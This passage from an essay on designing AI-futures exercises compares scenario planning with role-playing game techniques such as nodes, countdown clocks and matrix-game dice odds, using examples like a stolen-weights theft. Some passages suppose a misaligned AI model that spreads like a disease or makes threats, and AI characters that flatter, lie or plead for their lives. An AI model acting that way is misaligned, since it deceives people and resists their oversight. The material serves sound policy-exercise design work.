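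The British government used a similar method, described in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Officials first worked with more than 70 experts in 2023. They chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, and cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13 by removing the implausible ones. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because officials separated job losses from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two, and takes off in one.

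Neither team assigned probabilities to its scenarios. The experts picked the British government's original five futures for variety, so the fact that a policy works in four of them doesn't mean it has an 80 per cent chance of success.

### One policy in two futures

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios on a chart whose axes are the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. In The Plateau, progress stalls and many groups develop AI. In Big AI, agents become highly capable and a few American companies control them. The other three are Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-off. The chart is only an approximate guide to the scenarios, which the team built from nine variables.

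In The Plateau, a government lets developers publish powerful models and builds public services on them. This works well until mid-2027, when the outcome comes to depend on one company's enormous training run. If the run disappoints, open models keep AI cheap and most people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model four months later, with guardrails meant to stop anyone retraining it for malicious purposes. European governments decline to restrict open models because they rely on them for public services and face rising healthcare costs. In December a research collective breaks the guardrails, and ransomware soon cripples local governments and retailers. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models in 2028, but they can't recall the models already in circulation.

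In Big AI, the policy fails because new open models become scarce. Deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models in 2027, and investors want companies to keep their best systems closed. A government that has planned its services around open models must use old ones or start paying for closed ones. But in one ending, a handful of companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. In that case, a mediocre model that the state can run itself could be very valuable.

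The health ministry's planners would learn from this that criminals can download open models and use them to attack its hospitals. Their own grid missed this risk because they had treated open models as a convenience for the ministry. The backup plan therefore also needs a security budget.

The Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It considered those futures plausible but less relevant to policy, so its scenarios are not evidence that such models usually lead to disaster.

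The Plateau scenario is also out of date. In it, progress has flattened by late 2026, but the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures that the Government Office for Science cites. The scenario's broken guardrails don't depend on a slowdown, so it is still worth testing a policy against them.

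### Working backwards, and writing one detailed path

Planners can also work backward from an outcome, a method often called backcasting. They describe the outcome, such as a treaty between the United States and China in 2030, and ask what must have been in place a year earlier, then a year before that, until they reach the present.

The AI Futures Project had to do some of this while writing a scenario about how the US government should act. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recounts that the writers wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either built a superhuman programmer. They then realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. In a grid, they could have entered "yes" in the treaty column without explaining how the countries would check compliance.

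The group is best known for a single detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company automates its own AI research while a Chinese competitor follows close behind. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. More than 100 people gave feedback, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

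*AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises its authors had run, approximately 25 according to the scenario itself and "more than a dozen" according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. They value the exercises because someone playing a government will look for ways around a treaty, while an author might assume the government would keep it. The scenario now shapes the group's exercise too, which opens in April 2027 of the published story, so a later session that ends much as the scenario does isn't independent support for it.

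The best argument for a single path is that it forces people to say what happens next. Someone whose strategy is to "beat China to AGI", for example, has to describe the year after the win. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether the winner would sabotage Chinese laboratories, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The group makes a similar point about laws that would hold AI companies liable for harm. In its 2027 story, a company has an AI it doesn't trust and a competitor two months behind. The group thinks liability would do little to change what the company does at that point, although it accepts that such laws might help in a future where human misuse is the main danger.

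The group acknowledges two drawbacks of detailed scenarios. Readers can't tell which details the writers are confident about and which they needed to keep the story moving. Detail also makes a future seem more likely, including to the people who wrote it. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many other plausible futures, and it writes more than one scenario.

A single path is better for finding the missing step in a long plan, such as the technology for verifying a pause. It is a poor basis for the health ministry's contract, which could go wrong if progress is slower or faster than expected.

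For a role-play, organisers need a detailed path only as far as the first turn, because the players decide what happens after that. The British scenarios are convenient starting points for a game about UK policy because they leave out any new action by the UK government, which the players can supply. Organisers can still draw injects from the futures they don't choose. If the health ministry's game starts with slow progress and open models, then in the third turn the facilitator can introduce the bill to license the publication of weights and see whether anyone asks about the hospitals.

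## How scenario books, adventure modules and foresight games organise open play

Organisers have to prepare a scenario's second turn without knowing what the players will do in the first. They can't write a scene for every possibility. If players choose between three options six times, and no two sequences of choices lead to the same scene, the organisers need to write 1,093 scenes, and each group will see only seven.

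Hobby designers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and futures researchers faced it when they began turning scenarios into games. Scenario and setting books describe a world in which many stories could happen. Adventure modules describe one troubled place, the people in it and what they are hiding. In a foresight game, the designer sets the roles, steps and prompts, and the players supply most of the content.

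### Setting books

David Pulver's *Transhuman Space*, a role-playing game setting that Steve Jackson Games published in 2002, describes the solar system in 2100. China and the United States are struggling for control of Mars, and the Royal Navy patrols the asteroid belt. Genetically enhanced people live alongside artificial intelligences, and sentient computers are demanding human rights.

A book like this has no plot. It typically provides a dated history up to the day play begins and main factions with conflicting aims, and it leaves the conflicts open for players to influence. It also suggests ways into the story, which gamers call hooks. For the dispute over rights in *Transhuman Space*, one group could play lawyers and another could play machines on the run from their owners. *A High-Tech Sandbox*, an essay in Black Gate, describes *Transhuman Space* as worth returning to, though its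 writer rarely used a setting more than once.

A detailed world helps the game master improvise without contradicting earlier sessions. If the players abandon Mars for the asteroid belt, the game master can look up who is there and what they want. According to RPGnet's *Transhuman Space*, the setting favours plausibility and has no aliens or faster-than-light travel, so a game master can't use either to get out of a difficulty.

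*AI 2027* similarly gives all the players in the AI Futures Project's exercise the same history. But *Transhuman Space* is about 240 pages long, and few ministers will read that much before a game. Organisers of an AI exercise can give each team a page or two and keep the rest, including who owns which chips and what each government secretly knows, for the facilitator.

### Situations, nodes and clues

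An adventure module is narrower and more detailed, and its author has to decide how much of the action to script. In *Don't Prep Plots*, Justin Alexander advises game masters not to script any of it.

Alexander's example comes from a published adventure, with the names changed. The heroes chase some villains by ship and find a drifting wreck, where one of the villains has turned into a monster and killed the crew. They kill the monster and rescue a survivor, who gives them a clue to the mountain temple where the other villains are waiting to assassinate them. Alexander breaks this plot into eight steps. The players could upset any of them, for example by riding down the coast or sailing past the wreck. Even if they were 90 per cent likely to go along with each step, they would complete the sequence only 43 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the game master would have to push them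 back onto it.

To run the same adventure as an open situation, the game master needs the city, the wreck, the temple, the local navy and the villains. The plotted version needs nearly all of these too. The game master decides what the villains want and when the navy will find the wreck. The players may then go straight to the temple and never see the wreck.

Alexander gives opponents goals and resources instead of scripted reactions. A Mafia boss might have two squads of thugs, a trained assassin, a hiding place in a tavern and a policeman on the payroll. The game master doesn't plan when the boss will use each one, because an unexpected first move by the players usually makes any plan for their second move worthless. In an AI exercise, a facilitator playing a foreign intelligence service could work from a similar list, with a source inside the company, a team of hackers and an ambassador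 who can deny involvement.

Players in an open adventure need a way to find out where they can go. Alexander's solution is to build the adventure from linked nodes, which can be places, people or events. *The Secret Life of Nodes* (2020), on his website The Alexandrian, explains that players who learn about a node can go there and will usually find information that leads them to others. One sample node on the site is a corrupt police officer, whom the players can question or follow to two of his accomplices' hideouts.

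The author should include at least three clues for any conclusion the players need to reach, which the Alexandrian calls the Three Clue Rule. If players had an independent 50% chance of missing each clue, the game would stall half the time with one clue but only one time in eight with three.

The Alexandrian also inverts the rule, saying that players who have any three clues will very probably reach at least one conclusion. An author can put three clues in the opening node, each pointing to a different place, and in each of those places put clues to the other two. With these nine clues, every place has three clues leading to it, and the players can visit the places in any order. Alexander used dozens of linked nodes in one campaign, which, according to The Alexandrian, allowed hundreds of outcomes that nobody had to plan.

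The Three Clue Rule is useful when organisers need players to reach the next problem. It is a bad rule for an exercise that tests whether a company would notice a theft, because the extra clues would make the theft easier to notice than a real one. The organisers of such a test have to accept that players may miss the theft.

Alexander accepts that many great games have had plots, and that players used to following a set path may do badly without one. Researchers may also need to fix events in advance to keep teams comparable, as Lamparth and colleagues did in their Taiwan game.

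### Fronts and countdown clocks

Opponents with goals will pursue them even when the players are busy elsewhere. In the first edition of *Apocalypse World*, Vincent Baker's 2010 game about survivors in a ruined world, game masters prepare for this by grouping linked threats into "fronts" and writing down what each threat is trying to bring about.

Critical Hits' *Tales of the Apocalypse Part 3 Prepping the Game* (2010) describes how one game master prepared for open play. The first session left some questions open, such as why a rebellion was brewing in a settlement called Shanty Town. The game master then created a front with four threats. A paranoid warlord wanted to wipe out Shanty Town, and his fortress would start shelling it unless the players stopped it in time. The other threats were traitors in two of the gangs and a man who wore suits of human skin. The game master broke the warlord's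 plan into steps, to cross off as the warlord completed them or the players thwarted him, but prepared no scenes and did not know which threats the players would ignore.

The fantasy game *Dungeon World* also uses fronts. LaTorra and Koebel's *Dungeon World Fronts* tells game masters to imagine the world without the players' characters and ask what each danger would do. Every danger has a driving impulse, a series of "grim portents" as things get worse, and an "impending doom" at the end. In one example, a college of magicians has found an ancient gate in the far north without understanding its power. If nobody interferes, the college will find the key, harness the gate's power and seize control. Meanwhile the gate will open, and the angels who guard it will pass judgement on humanity. The designer of an AI exercise could keep most of this structure and replace the college with a company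 and the gate with its latest model.

LaTorra and Koebel also ask for one to three "stakes questions", which the game master wants answered but has to leave open until play settles them. In an exploratory exercise, these would be the research questions. Writing them down beforehand makes it harder for the facilitator to steer the game towards a favourite answer.

A countdown clock shows how close a threat is. The Daily Apocalypse's *Threat Countdown Clocks* (2017) quotes the instructions from the second edition of *Apocalypse World*. The clock has six segments, three before nine o'clock and three after, and the game master notes what will happen at each stage. Players can still prevent the threatened event until nine o'clock. Between nine and twelve it is inevitable, but they have time to brace for it, and at twelve it happens in full.

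If a listed event happens during play, the game master moves the clock to that point. If the game master moves the clock for another reason, the event listed at the new point happens. The game master lists events within the players' control only with an "if". When the players change the situation so much that the countdown no longer makes sense, the game master crosses it out.

Jason D'Angelo, who writes The Daily Apocalypse, thinks tools like this help game masters avoid biasing the outcome. A facilitator who has written down that the thieves will finish copying a model on the third night will find it hard to change that to the fifth just because the company's team is doing well.

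The second edition dropped fronts and had game masters arrange threats on a map. According to Indie Game Reading Club's *Apocalypse Tuesdays*, nearly everything now counts as a threat, including the ground the characters stand on and the truck they drive. The reviewer found this easier to prepare but felt overwhelmed by the number of possible moves and developed only a handful of threats in more detail. LaTorra and Koebel similarly warn that three or four fronts at once can get complicated. A facilitator with ten minutes between turns probably can't manage more than three or four clocks.

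### Foresight games

In 2013 and 2014, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 40 experts write four scenarios for a sustainable European economy in 2035. Bontoux, Bengtsson and colleagues then spent four months turning the scenarios into a board game so that people who had not taken part in the study could explore them (*The JRC Scenario Exploration System*, 2016).

*Scenario Exploration System* (Borzacchiello, Sanchez Lopez and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for a later edition about farming, forestry and other industries that use biological materials. A session takes three hours. Four players act as a primary producer, a business, a policy maker and a consumer, and a fifth is the "public voice", who judges what the others do. Each of the four invents the details of their role and a long-term goal. The facilitator chooses a scenario and hands out resource tokens. The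 number of tokens depends on the role and the scenario, and they have to last for three rounds, set 10, 20 and 30 years ahead.

At the start of the first round, the facilitator turns over a card describing an outside development, such as new international trade rules. The facilitator combines this with details from the scenario to tell a short story about the world in ten years' time. The players roll a die to decide who goes first. Each player then takes one action, using a card such as "lobby" or "adopt new tech", and backs it with some of their resource tokens.

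When all four have acted, the public voice distributes up to ten red tokens, with at least one for each action. The number of resource tokens multiplied by the number of red tokens gives the score. A round about forests might go like this:

| Player | Action | Resource tokens | Red tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy maker | Restricts the felling of old trees | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Business | Develops packaging made from wood | 5 | 2 | 10 |
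| Forest owner | Plants a wider mix of species | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Consumer | Campaigns against packaging | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each player can also use one "real life" card during the round and follow its instructions. The facilitator then adds up the scores and tells a story about what happened.

From the second round on, players can collaborate. If the policy maker puts three tokens on a new rule, the business adds two, and the public voice gives it four red tokens, each partner scores 5 × 4 = 20. Without the business, the policy maker would have scored 3 × 4 = 12. After three rounds, the players assess how close they came to their goals. They then play a contrasting scenario with the same roles and goals but a different distribution of tokens.

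These rules leave out much of what an umpire does in a wargame. The score depends on how many tokens the players spent and how much one person liked the action, so nobody has to decide whether the action would have worked. The scenario details for the later rounds are already written on the cards. The facilitator works the players' actions into the story, but those actions can't move the world into a different scenario. The game is therefore suitable for asking how a ministry would cope in a particular future, but not whether anyone could prevent it.

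The debrief is important. Bontoux, Bengtsson and colleagues found that players who had little time left for it often didn't fully understand what they had been through. The 2022 timetable still allows only 15 minutes for discussion, though organisers can extend it.

*A Game for all Seasons* (Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues, 2019) reports that in later surveys about three quarters of players typically said they enjoyed the game, and players rated it 7 to 8 out of 10 on average for helping them think strategically and about the long term. The people who ran the surveys had also helped develop the game, and the ratings don't measure whether players' ideas about the future improved.

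At a session in Reykjavik, four tables discussed what to do with waste fishing nets, using the same roles, goals and scenarios in the same order, and came up with largely consistent ideas. This suggests that the results don't depend entirely on who took part. But the shared materials may have led the groups to the same ideas, and their agreement doesn't show that the ideas were right.

Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues also noticed that players had trouble using the long-term trends that the facilitator presented at the start, perhaps because the action on the board distracted them. Players in an AI game could likewise overlook slow changes, such as the falling price of running a model. The facilitator would have to bring these up again in each round.

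The game is easy to adapt. For one edition, the organisers developed a way for 10 to 15 people to draw up a two-axis grid of futures in the morning and turn each future into a three-step story in the afternoon. They then only have to choose the roles and allocate the tokens. The health ministry that is deciding which AI to use in its hospitals already has a grid, so it could have a playable version within a day. Knowledge4Policy's *The Scenario Exploration System (SES)*, which the Commission updated in July 2026, lists six editions on subjects including space tourism and melanoma treatment, but none on AI.

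The Thing From The Future, a card game by Stuart Candy and Jeff Watson, needs even less preparation. In the original version, players draw cards that specify a type of future and how far away it is, a setting or theme, a kind of object, and a mood, then invent an object that fits. The cards might call for a hospital sign that makes people feel relieved, ten years into a period of collapse. Nobody plays an opponent, so the game can't show how a conflict would develop, but it is a quick way to find details for a scenario or an inject.

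### One stolen model, written three ways

Take the company in the imagined 2029 game that kept its strongest model secret from Washington, and suppose that someone steals the weights. In a setting book, the theft is part of the history:

> **The Tacoma copy.** In March 2029, somebody copied the weights of an unreleased model from a company in Tacoma. The US government blames China, and China blames a criminal gang. At least three groups now run the copy, and a hospital chain in Manila may be a fourth. **Hooks:** A former security engineer is selling the company's access logs. A patient's family wants to know who or what prescribed the wrong dose.

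The players can't prevent this theft, but they decide who they are, which of the consequences interests them, and what to do about it. The facilitator still has to work out who stole the model, but can leave that open until somebody investigates.

An adventure module has the theft in progress:

> **Node: the security office in Tacoma.** Dana Orr, the head of security, wants to find the leak before the board hears of it. Mark Ellery, an engineer, is copying the weights for money. He thinks the buyer is a competitor, but it is a foreign intelligence service.
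>
> **Clues to the server in Riga:** Ellery's account uploads files every night. He has an unpaid bill from a Latvian hosting firm. A colleague knows he flew to Riga twice last month.
>
> **Clock:** *3:00* A third of the weights are in Riga. *6:00* Two thirds are in Riga. *9:00* The copy is complete. *10:00* The buyer is running the model. *11:00* A contractor makes a second copy to sell. *12:00* Anyone can download the model.

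Here the players might arrest Ellery, watch him, send him corrupted files or tell the White House. If they cut off his account at six o'clock, the facilitator crosses out the rest. A team that raids the server at ten o'clock could still prevent a public release, and the facilitator should allow this even though the author assumed that release was inevitable once the copy was complete.

A foresight game might have just a card:

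> **Stolen model.** Anyone can now download the most capable AI in the world, and its developer can't withdraw it. Take one action and decide how many tokens to spend on it.

This leaves the players to decide how the theft happened, what the model can do and how people are using it, rather than giving them a thief to catch. A policy maker might pay for better security at hospitals while a business offers to run the stolen model more cheaply than the original, and the public voice decides which of them deserves support.

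The module would best suit a company that wants to examine its own response, because it gives players people to question and a deadline. The card would suit the health ministry, which can't stop the theft but may have to deal with the results for years. The setting entry is best for a long series of games, where the players may not come across the Manila hospital until the third session.

### How these formats differ from scenario planning

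These formats and professional scenario planning all rely on plausible worlds, a few important uncertainties, actors with motives, and signs of what may be coming. They differ mainly in who decides what happens and when.

| | Scenario planning | Setting book | Adventure module | Foresight game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key uncertainties | Axes of a grid, or a list of questions | Conflicts that the author leaves unsettled | Stakes questions | A choice of contrasting scenarios |
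| Actors' motives | Planners work them out | The author gives each faction its aims | The author gives each opponent a goal and resources | Players write their own goals |
| Early signs | Events to watch for in the real world | Rumours and hooks | Clues and the first steps on a clock | Cards that the facilitator reveals each round |
| Who writes the story | The planners | The author up to the first day of play, then the group | The players and the facilitator | The designer writes the world, and the players write their actions |
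| Whether opponents answer back | Only as the planners imagine | Yes, once play begins | Yes, usually through the facilitator | Partly, by competing or collaborating |
| What mainly guides events | Plausibility and usefulness for a decision | What makes for interesting play | Danger and the players' choices | The scenario and the public voice's approval |

Organisers need to take care when they move early signs from one format to another, because a planner's sign has to distinguish between futures, while a step on a clock only has to fit one story. For example, steady uploads at night are a good first step in a story about a theft, but an ordinary backup can produce the same traffic. A company that used the clock as a list of warning signs would therefore raise many false alarms.

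Scenario planners usually care more about likelihood than game masters do, but they also choose futures for variety or relevance to policy. Adventure designers choose dangerous events for a similar reason, to give players something they need to respond to, but each event must also hold the attention of a group of players.

### Genre habits and human-like AI

People playing out an imagined future tend to fill the gaps with stories they already know. Someone with ten minutes to prepare for playing a superintelligence will probably borrow from AI characters in films, which often have a single voice, a grudge and a plan they explain to the hero. The player also thinks at human speed and can hold only one conversation at a time, whereas hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

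Game designs can make this worse. LaTorra and Koebel list six types of impending doom, all severe, including tyranny, pestilence and destruction. They also advise game masters who are unsure what to do next to advance a danger to its next portent. That keeps a fantasy game exciting, but in an AI exercise it would turn every neglected problem into a catastrophe, even though many real problems never become serious.

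Setting books can distort the future in the other direction. A game set in 2100 has to leave human characters something worth doing, so its author has a reason to stop the AIs from running everything. *Transhuman Space* also clearly draws on earlier fiction, such as Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* and the film *Ghost in the Shell*, according to its SF Encyclopedia entry.

One remedy is to let dice decide what the AI does, as Intelligence Rising does, but then nobody can bargain with it. *Apocalypse World* offers a compromise, because its game masters give impulses to things that aren't people. The threat types in lumpley games' *Interactive Core Threats* (2025) include warlords, diseases, landscapes and institutions. The reviewer at Indie Game Reading Club had to choose a type for the "psychic maelstrom", a mysterious force in the game, and settled on an affliction.

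The designer of an AI exercise can ask the same question about a misaligned model. As a warlord, it would make threats and offer deals. As a disease, it would spread to any computer it could reach and would not negotiate. As an institution, it would keep applying its rules while people found them increasingly hard to work around. Organisers who have time for two sessions could run the same scenario with two of these types. If the governments cooperate against the disease but not against the warlord, the result depends on the designers' assumption about how the AI behaves.

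Countdown clocks help only if their author doesn't share everyone else's habits. Someone who knows the technology should check the steps before play, and the author should include at least one way for the threat to fizzle out. In the debrief, the facilitator can say which of the main events seemed likely and which were added because the game was dragging.

Designers can also overcorrect. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about AI, so an AI character that flatters, lies or pleads for its life may be realistic. Players in a game set in 2029 have to guess which of these behaviours AI systems will still show by then.

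## Rules that turn players' actions into outcomes

Much of what happens in a role-play exercise needs no ruling from the facilitator. If the president in the imagined 2029 game asks the chief executive for access to the hidden model, the person playing the chief executive can answer. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, calls it a common error to argue that another player has agreed to something when anyone can ask that player directly. The facilitator has to rule only on matters that no player controls, such as whether an FBI raid finds the model or whether a new training method works.

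### Who or what decides

The quickest way is free adjudication, in which the facilitator decides what happens, as in the Prussians' free war game. A good facilitator can rule on anything the players think of, from a cyberattack to a papal statement on AI, without stopping to look it up. But the facilitator can become a "dominant player", according to the UK Government's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Mouat thinks a game may lose much of its value if players attribute the outcome to the facilitator's decisions instead of their own. Facilitators may also soften extreme results, for example by letting a raid that should have failed completely turn up a few documents. The UK Government warns that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

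A separate panel of experts knows more than one facilitator can. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for war games at the US Naval War College. The panel there usually works apart from the players and tells each side only what its commanders would find out. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. When a game has two moves a day, the panel has about two hours to turn each batch of orders into a coherent story, and sorting them can take up to a third of that time.

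Players are usually unhappy with the results. They see only part of the battle, so a setback can look like the panel's mistake, and some stop taking the game seriously. Pellegrino also points out that experts follow rules too, but their rules are in their heads and come largely from peacetime careers. He isn't sure that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea. A panel ruling on the deployment of a superintelligence would have even less experience.

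Fixed rules, or rigid adjudication, replace the expert with tables, formulas or a computer program. Players who take the same action face the same odds, and they can trace how a result came about. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked the designer of the commercial board game *Gulf Strike* to adapt it to the crisis, and play began five hours later. In several sessions before the ground war, the fighting lasted only two turns and the American side had almost no losses. Army analysts disagreed with this result, but the real ground war was also short and one-sided.

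*Gulf Strike* dealt with tanks and aircraft, whose performance people had measured. Even in naval games, rules cover some things much better than others. Craig Koerner told the Naval War College forum that his programme assesses every shot with tables that both sides can open, but can't model how an overloaded headquarters might overlook a vulnerable ship. Computers add another difficulty because, as OpAnalytics notes, players generally see only the screen, not the rules behind it. Many games therefore use a semi-rigid method, in which the adjudicator applies the rule but may overrule the result.

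Any of these methods can include dice. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* treats the referee's influence and the influence of chance as separate dimensions, so a panel can set the odds and then roll. Dice stop the facilitator from choosing the ending, and they make players think about what to do if a good plan fails. Some officials find dice childish. Mouat tells them they needn't roll if they can find an argument that everyone agrees can't fail. In his experience, special forces soldiers and senior commanders have no problem with dice.

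When a game uses dice, someone still has to set the odds. "Likely" can mean quite different things to two people, and Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, observes that English has no adjective most people understand as a 30 per cent chance, so facilitators should ask for numbers. One unlucky roll can also change the course of the whole game, and people may later remember the result as a lesson about policy. Mouat accepts that chance can be a distraction when leaders' decisions matter most, and that many successful games don't use it.

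### The matrix game

In a matrix game, the players' arguments set the odds and dice usually decide the result. A player states an action, its measurable effect, and reasons why it would work. The others give reasons why it might not. If nobody objects, or the case is compelling, the action succeeds automatically. Otherwise, in the version Mouat calls weighted probabilities, the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more. The player adds 1 to the roll for each strong reason in favour and subtracts 1 for each strong reason against.

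| Net reasons | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two in favour | 5 or more | 83% |
| One in favour | 6 or more | 72% |
| Even | 7 or more | 58% |
| One against | 8 or more | 42% |
| Two against | 9 or more | 28% |
| Three against | 10 or more | 17% |

The percentages come from counting the 36 ways two dice can land. Twenty-one of them, or 58 per cent, add up to 7 or more. With one net reason in favour, the five ways of rolling a 6 also succeed, which raises the chance to 26 in 36, or 72 per cent.

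Suppose the US government's player in the 2029 game says, "The FBI takes control of the hidden model within a week." The player gives two reasons why this would succeed. An engineer has told the FBI which data centre the model is in, and the company needs federal permits, so its board won't want a fight. The company's player replies that its lawyers can ask a judge to block the search. With two reasons for and one against, the action has a 72 per cent chance of success.

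Other players then object. One says that few FBI agents would recognise a set of model weights, another that the company's engineers could mislead them, and a third that news of the raid would crash the stock market. If the facilitator counts all three objections, there are four reasons against and two in favour, and the chance drops to 28 per cent.

Under Mouat's guide, the facilitator could count the reasons differently. A stock market crash would be a consequence of the raid, so it has no bearing on whether the raid succeeds. The other two objections are much the same, and the facilitator can count a few weaker reasons as one. That leaves two reasons on each side and a 58 per cent chance of success. A roll of 3 and 4 would then get the FBI the model, though it would have failed under the first count.

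The facilitator therefore still has a lot of power in a matrix game, but has to use it openly. The reasons also help explain the outcome afterwards. If the raid fails, everyone already knows that the judge could be why. Players can use a very high or low roll to decide how well or badly the action went, so a double six might also get the FBI the company's research notes.

The rule also makes actions more likely to succeed than fail. Mouat says that the 58 per cent starting chance gives the game a "narrative bias", which keeps the story moving. If six parties each take one action per turn for six turns, about 21 of the 36 actions would succeed at those odds, compared with 18 at even odds. Unopposed actions succeed without a roll. A matrix game about AI will therefore probably produce more events than the players' arguments alone would justify. Designers who want exactly 50 per cent can use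 one red and one green die and count a 7 as a success only when the red die is higher.

For policy and analytical games, Mouat now prefers to have everyone in the room estimate an action's chance of success. After a short exchange of reasons, each person silently chooses a probability card, and they all reveal their cards together. The facilitator takes the most common or the middle estimate, then rolls percentage dice. If seven people choose 30, 30, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 90 per cent, both methods give 70, while the average would be about 59. The organisers should choose between the two methods before they see the cards.

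Voting with cards keeps the loudest person from setting the odds and records how much the group disagreed. But competitive players may vote for their own side, so Mouat suggests that they may have to sit out votes on their own actions. The cards also won't help much if everyone has the same mistaken idea of how AI works. Mouat would ask experts whether a particular hacking attack is possible, for example, but not how a government would respond to it.

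Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at the research organisation CNA, told the Naval War College forum that debate works well with few players and with new subjects, where nobody knows what numbers to put into a model. He also argued that a more detailed model barely improves a game's accuracy, because people are so bad at predicting their own future decisions. This reasoning is persuasive for a game about a treaty, but less so when the ending depends on whether an AI system is safe, since that is a technical fact that even good role-playing can't establish.

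### Scarcity and secrecy

Mouat normally allows each party one action per turn, partly because the choice shows what the party thinks is most urgent. The party's other work continues in the background. In Intelligence Rising, each team has two policy actions per turn and separately decides how to divide its research effort.

Limiting each team to one action per turn affects the balance of power. Mouat describes a Baltic game in which the sponsor wants eight countries, which gives Russia one action against seven. An AI game with the US government, four American companies and Britain on one side and the Chinese government on the other would have nearly the same imbalance, with six actions against one. Mouat would combine some of the allies and add parties with their own aims. He also puts rival factions on one team, where they have to agree or lose their turn. This would suit an American government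 whose commerce and defence departments disagree about selling chips to China.

Budgets make players choose between actions they could otherwise take together. Intelligence Rising has scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power. Teams' actions can change these scores, and the facilitator uses them to decide results. An early version also had a "world chaos" score for global instability. If stealing a competitor's model uses up cyber power, a government has less left to protect its own. This is a good dilemma but may be unrealistic, because people who are good at breaking into computers often know how to defend them.

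In many games, some information has to stay secret. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which gamed submarine attacks on convoys from 1942 to 1945, had players look at the board through a screen that restricted their view, and they could not see the submarines' tracks. Organisers of an AI game can keep the government team in another room and show it only what the company has disclosed.

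Players in a matrix game can also hide an action by writing it down, giving it to the facilitator, and waiting for another player to trigger it. Mouat's example is Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign, which filled an email server with fake documents for hackers to steal. A player running an AI company could plant a worthless set of model weights in the same way. The facilitator has to insist on a precise description, or the player may later claim that the trap covered every computer in the building. Mouat also warns that too many secret actions slow the game down and spoil the atmosphere.

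In Intelligence Rising, teams commit to their orders before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the orders together. This makes agreements harder to keep. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training larger models. If they announced their research plans one after the other, the second team could respond at once to any cheating by the first. With hidden orders, each team has to trust the other and may not discover cheating for several turns. Real governments can't easily see inside each other's data centres either, so the rule is reasonable. But the designers should tell players whether they can pay for inspections, because otherwise a treaty may fail more because of how the order sheet was written than because of how the two countries would behave.

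Games often represent a secure site as a series of layers. A group trying to steal a model might have to get past the company's network, its staff checks and the encryption on the weights, and would need one successful action for each. If the group makes one attempt per turn with a 58 per cent chance of success, getting through all three layers would take just over five turns on average, which is most of a six-turn game. Mouat recommends no more than three layers, so that one target doesn't take over the session. This limit is sensible for pacing, but it doesn't reflect how well real companies protect their models.

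### How games represent AI progress

Most AI games need a rule for how fast the technology improves. A common choice is a technology tree, a chart in which earlier inventions unlock later ones. In the 2020 version of the Cambridge game, each invention also made certain products possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the designers later simplified the tree to two lanes with rising levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

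A technology tree spares the facilitator from having to improvise advances in AI during the game, and it lets players plan ahead. But the designers have already decided which inventions matter and what order they come in. Players can't discover a cheaper route to advanced AI unless it is already on the tree. A facilitator could leave a few boxes blank or keep a second tree hidden, but the designers would still have chosen the surprises.

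Players move through the tree by assigning research effort. Avin and colleagues gave each organisation a limited amount of AI "talent" and let it roll one die for each unit it assigned to a project. If a project succeeds when any die shows 4 or more, one die gives a 50 per cent chance of success, two give 75 per cent and three give 87.5 per cent. According to Professional Wargaming, a British website for people who run such games, players faced with this kind of roll act as though a second die doubled their chance.

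The rule also rewards spreading effort across projects. A team that puts three units into one project has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting that invention, while a team that puts one unit into each of three projects gets 1.5 inventions on average. Real developers have strong reasons to concentrate their effort, because the most advanced models need enormous computing power. A designer who wants players to concentrate too can require three successes to complete a project.

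Some games add a speed-up multiplier, which represents AI helping with AI research. A multiplier of 2 means a team does two weeks' worth of research in one. *AI 2027* uses the same idea. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is a rough starting value, but designers have to guess how the multiplier will rise after that. Small differences in the rule they choose can affect the outcome.

In a game where each new level of AI takes 12 points of research, one company might earn 4 points per turn and another 3. If research speed stays constant, the leader reaches the third level after nine turns, with the other company three quarters of a level behind. If each new level doubles a company's research speed, the leader gets there after five and a quarter turns and is almost one and a half levels ahead, even though it played no better. A rule that let the slower company copy published work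 could shrink the gap again.

The last common mechanism is a safety check, like the roll that Intelligence Rising uses when a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI. Designers can let earlier safety research improve the odds or haste worsen them. The check gives players a reason to care about safety before the end of the game, but nobody knows what the odds should be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Intelligence Rising's facilitators differed in how they resolved the safety of an advanced system, so two games with identical play could have ended differently depending on who ran them.

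### When the rules decide the result

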